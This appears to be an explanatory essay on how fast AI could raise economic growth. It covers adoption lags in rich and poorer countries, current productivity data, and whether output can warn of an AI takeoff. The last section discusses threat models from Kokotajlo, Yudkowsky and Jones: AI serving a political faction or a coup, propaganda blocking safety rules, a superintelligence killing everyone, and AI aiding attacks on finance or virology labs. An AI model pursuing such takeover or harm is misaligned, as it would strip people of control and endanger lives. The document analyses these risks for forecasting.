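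Faster AI research shortens the research lag much more than the adoption lag. Latham-Proença thinks that AI research and software firms could change within a few years, while power plants, factories, regulation and reorganisation would take roughly another decade. He therefore uses 15 years for rich countries, but he is unsure of this number and considers anything from 5 to 30.

In his model, firms automate a task once a machine costs less than a worker. Machines get cheaper at a steady rate, but few tasks are very easy or very hard to automate, so the share of automated work follows an S-shaped curve. Growth therefore responds slowly at first. With his central values, it rises from 2% a year to about 4.4% after five years, then to 12% after ten and 18% after fifteen.

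Productivity statistics don't show an acceleration yet. US total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.8% in 2025, about half as fast as in 2024. Jones and Tonetti cite one economist's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, and a reply with an estimate of 0.7 points. The lower figure would be too small to detect in any single year, and even the higher one is no bigger than the drop in TFP growth between 2024 and 2025.

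AI could therefore already be helping a lot in some firms without showing up clearly in national output. Suppose it makes workers who earn a tenth of all wages 20% more productive, and wages are two thirds of national income. Output rises by about 1.3%. Spread over three years, that adds less than half a percentage point to growth each year. The boost ends once those workers have the tools, unless AI improves or reaches more people. A fourfold gain reported by staff at one AI company is even weaker evidence about national output, because so few people work there.

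Cost can also keep firms from using AI. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that bills for AI use are becoming too big even for rich companies. Even if a model is good enough to replace a worker, a firm won't make the switch if running the model costs more than the worker's wages.

### How much later would poorer countries benefit?

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, expects poorer countries to automate later, partly because their workers cost less. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. An employer would save $15,000 a year by replacing a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle, but lose $48,000 a year by replacing one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates and often have unreliable electricity. More of their output comes from physical work such as farming,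 which AI will probably automate later than office work.

In the accompanying model, a poorer country follows the same path of automation as a rich one, but a fixed number of years behind:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × number of halvings needed

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in the poorer country, their cost has to halve about 3.3 times before they are worth buying there. If the cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years. Comparing wages alone would exaggerate the machines' disadvantage, because workers who earn less may also produce less. An accountant in Malawi might earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but may also complete less work.

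Latham-Proença checked the ten years against a study by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached the slowest countries six to eight years after the fastest. But across all 25 technologies, even after a technology had arrived, non-Western countries used it on average only 47% as intensively as Western countries did. He added a few years to account for this lower use, and he also takes lags of 15 or 20 years seriously.

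This model has a fixed lag, like Nelson and Phelps's simpler one, but growth at the frontier is speeding up, so the same ten-year lag reduces income by more and more. The table shows the results of his equations with the central values. The last column compares the poorer country's income with what it would have been if AI had arrived there at the same time as in rich countries.

| Years from start | Growth in rich countries | Growth in poorer countries | Income without the delay |
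|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.5% | the same |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.5% | 1.04 times as high |
| 10 | 12.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 times |
| 15 | 18.0% | 4.9% | 2.7 times |
| 20 | 18.0% | 12.7% | 4.4 times |
| 25 | 18.0% | 18.5% | 5.0 times |

Poorer countries still gain a lot. Average income in the model rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 over 25 years, compared with about $8,000 if AI had no effect. Without the delay, it would reach about $108,000.

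These numbers depend on full automation, including nearly all physical work. If machines take over only half of the work that people now do, growth in rich countries peaks at 7.7%, and a ten-year delay leaves poorer countries' incomes 1.8 times lower rather than five times lower. Many forecasters expect even slower growth. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which AI experts forecast growth of about 5% a year in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly, and economists forecast less.

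A fixed lag may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies such as electricity. He also worried that AI would do the low-wage factory work that countries have used as a first step in catching up. On the other hand, cheap expert advice from AI could help a country with too few chemical engineers run a chemical plant, and firms might adopt sooner if returns were very high. The lag also gets shorter if machine costs fall faster, so a very fast takeoff in rich countries is unlikely to come with a very long delay elsewhere.

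Poorer countries could close the gap quickly if growth by then comes from ideas that anyone can copy for free. The gap could last if growth comes from machines, because poorer countries would have to buy them first.

### Can output warn us in time?

Paul Christiano uses world output to measure how gradual an AI takeoff is. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that the events that matter most might not show up in output. He was interested in the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and thought it could easily come before growth picked up.

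One of his reasons was that an AI costing $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers but might still be worth the money to a political faction. Another was that a coup can take less time than building factories. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, or AI propaganda might make it impossible to agree on safety rules. None of these would raise output much beforehand.

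Kokotajlo also argued from history, noting that European powers ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before the Industrial Revolution sped up world growth. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then, since Britain's population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the leading country is a better measure than world output, and that this history supported his argument less than he had thought. He still thought a gap between faster output growth and the point of no return was quite possible.

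Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Christiano in 2021. He expected regulation to keep growth near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly killed everyone. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approving and making it take months.

Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly weaker AI would come before any extremely powerful one, and should have almost as large an effect. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they have brains much like ours but achieve far less. Christiano answered in the same essay that the usefulness of AI should improve more smoothly because AI companies are trying to make useful products, whereas evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that small differences in design can make huge differences in effect, and that developers could still stumble on a design that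 generalised much more widely than any earlier one, as happened in human evolution.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect steady improvement in the AI that companies sell, but adoption lags would still keep output from being a good warning sign. Suppose the share of cognitive work AI can do rises from 20% to 100% in three years, as in Davidson's median, while firms in rich countries adopt it along the 15-year curve, starting on the same date. Growth would be only about 2.9% a year when AI became able to do all cognitive work. If the whole world followed that curve, output would later double in a little under four years but never in one year, so this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

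Output is still the right measure for questions about living standards. For early warning, Kokotajlo preferred the share prices of AI companies, because investors can react to profits they expect years later, though he thought share prices were imperfect too. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an economic reason for similar caution about relying on output. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them must be removed before growth can take off, but someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one. An AI that is superhuman only at programming might barely raise output, yet it could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.
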